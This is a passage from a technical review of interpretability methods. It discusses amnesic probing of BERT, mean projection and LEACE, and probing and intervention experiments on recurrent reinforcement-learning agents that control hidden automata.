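A linear probe predicts phrase boundaries accurately, but removing the information about them did not reduce performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal, though six properties are too few to rule out a correlation. The first row is weak evidence about grammatical relations, because removing 738 random directions did nearly as much damage.

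Whether BERT used a feature also depended on the situation. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word BERT had to predict, removing information about phrase starts and ends lowered its accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions. BERT may therefore make slight use of phrase boundaries when it predicts a hidden word. A game-playing agent could likewise ignore a feature for most of a match and depend on it in front of the goal.

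*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) proposes two methods that are more precise than removing hundreds of directions to delete one property. Mean projection removes the direction between the average states of the two classes, so deleting a yes-or-no feature removes only one direction. Afterwards both classes have the same average state. As in the two-unit example, the slope of the cross-entropy is then zero for every weight when all weights are zero, so the best logistic regression ignores the state. LEACE achieves the same result while changing the states as little as possible on average.

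These methods remove only what a linear probe can use, as *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) notes about the original procedure. In the state with three units u, v and uv, where the feature is uv, removing the third unit reduces logistic regression to chance, but an MLP can still compute the feature from the other two. If the policy head does so as well, the agent's behaviour won't change, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the agent doesn't use the feature. A recurrent agent can also recompute uv in its next memory update and store it again, so the researcher would have to repeat the removal at every timestep.

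Fitting an MLP probe to the changed states would expose this problem. If the MLP can still decode the feature, unchanged behaviour is weak evidence about whether the agent uses it. But if the agent plays much worse even though the MLP can still decode the feature, and removing random directions does no harm, then the agent depended on the linear copy and could not use the nonlinear one in its place. That result would be better evidence for the idea behind representational efficiency than a small gap between two probes.

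*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) contrasts amnesic probing with activation patching. In amnesic probing, researchers remove information to test whether the model needs it. In activation patching, they copy part of the activations from one input into the processing of another to test whether the information is enough to produce the behaviour.

### Agents that control a hidden automaton

*When Does Reward Teach State?*, by Allchin, uses tasks with a known hidden state, so researchers don't have to guess which features the agent needs, as they would in an ordinary game. Each task is an automaton that moves between a few states as it reads symbols. At each step, either the agent or chance picks the next symbol, each with probability 1/2. The agent sees every symbol but never the state, and receives a reward of 1 if the automaton ends in an accepting state.

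The simplest example is parity, where the agent wins if the sequence contains an even number of 1s. An agent that has kept count always wins if it controls the last symbol, but if chance picks that symbol, the agent wins half the time whatever it did before. The best achievable success rate is therefore ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 75%. Random play wins 50% of the time, or 0.67 of the optimum. Allchin computes the optimum for the other automata by working backwards from the last step, and reports each agent's success as a fraction of it.

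The agents have a GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM, with 128 units. A linear probe tries to read the automaton's state from the features that the agent uses to choose its action. The study calls the probe's lead over always guessing the most common state the "probe gap", which has nothing to do with the linear–MLP gap, so "lead over guessing" is a clearer name here. The study also measures what share of the possible lead a probe achieves:

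recovery = (accuracy − share of the most common state) / (1 − share of the most common state)

To check that the network can track the state, Allchin trained the same kind of GRU directly on the correct states. This GRU's accuracy was about 1 on all the automata, including on sequences much longer than those in training. A low probe score in an agent trained by reward therefore means the agent failed to learn the state, not that its network was too small.

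The main test used 153 randomly generated automata, with five agents trained on each. In 103 of the automata, no symbol ever sends two different states to the same next state. Automata with this property are called permutation automata, and parity is an example. They require the agent to keep an exact running record, because no symbol ever makes the past irrelevant. Average recovery was below 0.5, the study's threshold for failure, on 86 of the 103 permutation automata and 20 of the 50 others.

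A likely cause is that reward carries very little information about early actions. In parity, a single random symbol later in the game makes odd and even equally likely. If the agent does not yet react to later symbols, the learning signal from an action with s steps left shrinks at least as fast as ½ˢ, or about a thousandfold over ten steps. Allchin presents this as a possible explanation for the failures, not a proof that such tasks can't be learned.

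On these tasks, agents rarely earned a high reward when the probe could not decode the state. Of the 106 automata that failed the probe test, only two had average success of at least 0.85 of the optimum, and the median was 0.48. A decodable state was a less reliable sign of high reward. In a task where the sequence must end in 1000, the probe beat guessing by 62 percentage points, but the agents reached only 0.41 of the optimum.

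### Linear and MLP probes on the automaton agents

A low linear score could mean that an agent stores the state nonlinearly, so Allchin repeated the test using an MLP probe with one hidden layer, on both the agents' own play and random play.

| Probe | Games | Automata that fail | Of the original 106, still failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Agent's own | 106 | 106 |
| MLP | Agent's own | 103 | 103 |
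| Linear | Random play | 112 | 102 |
| MLP | Random play | 109 | 100 |

The MLP moved only three automata from failure to success, and none was a permutation automaton. Few studies have compared the two kinds of probe on recurrent agents trained by reward. The result supports the view that the agents had not learned the state, because a hidden layer would probably have recovered a state stored in a simple nonlinear form. The linear–MLP gap may still have been large, since an MLP could do considerably better on many automata without crossing the 0.5 threshold.

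When both probes do badly, as on some of the football features, it is often unclear how well any probe could have done. In the automaton tasks, a low score is easier to interpret because the sequence of symbols determines the state and a trained GRU can track it.

Allchin also pushed the agents' activations along the probe's direction and checked whether the most likely action changed to the one that the automaton's rules predict. In a task where the sequence must end in 101, the action changed as predicted in 4–47% of cases across five agents, compared with 4–7% for pushes of the same length in random directions. Two of the five agents responded no more to the probe's direction than to random ones, even though the state is easy to decode on this task. In seven other agents, trained with an extra objective of predicting the state, the rate was 32–68%, compared with 0–21% for random directions.

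Although the five agents had the same design and task, the linearly available state affected actions in some and apparently not in the other two. Those two might still use the state through a direction that the probe missed, as the Sokoban agent did for its own movements. An efficiency claim based on one agent's probe scores would not account for this variation.

### Features that only an MLP reads well

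The Sokoban and automaton interventions are based on linear probes, so they provide little evidence about features with a large linear–MLP gap. The original Othello study edited such a feature through its MLP probe, but linear probes could decode disc colour once it was relabelled, so the study is not a clear case of a network using a nonlinear code.

An agent can apparently do well while a linear probe misses much of the state. Allchin also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a language model, to control an automaton with seven states. At one point in training, the model reached 0.95 of the optimum. On activations at the end of the list of symbols, the linear probe's balanced accuracy was 0.62 and the MLP's was 0.99. However, the probe fits look unreliable. At a checkpoint from another run, the linear probe scored 0.80 and the MLP 0.21, and a well-fitted MLP should never score so far below a linear probe.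 Allchin did not report interventions on these states.

Testing a feature of this kind requires a different edit. In the two-unit example, adding any fixed vector flips the answer to "are u and v equal?" in at most two of the four states. For instance, adding (−2, 0) changes u from +1 to −1, but if u is already −1, the edit only makes u more negative. Pushing along a linear direction could therefore fail even if the agent always relies on the feature.

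One alternative is to edit the agent's state along the gradient of the MLP probe's output, which points in a different direction for each state. Tiny edits can change a flexible probe's output without affecting the agent, so a second, separately trained MLP should confirm that the feature has changed. Researchers can also avoid probes by using the simulator to create two versions of a game that differ only in the feature, running the agent through both, and swapping the recurrent states. If the agent then acts as it would in the other version, the state carries the difference in a form the agent can use, linear or not.

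The timing of the response would be evidence of how easily the agent can access a feature. Swapping the states should change the football agent's action at the same timestep if its policy head can read the feature, or 30 milliseconds later if the agent first has to compute the feature in its next memory update. Comparing this delay for "closest to the ball", which has almost no linear–MLP gap, and dribbling, which has the largest, would test whether the gap predicts how quickly the agent can use a feature.
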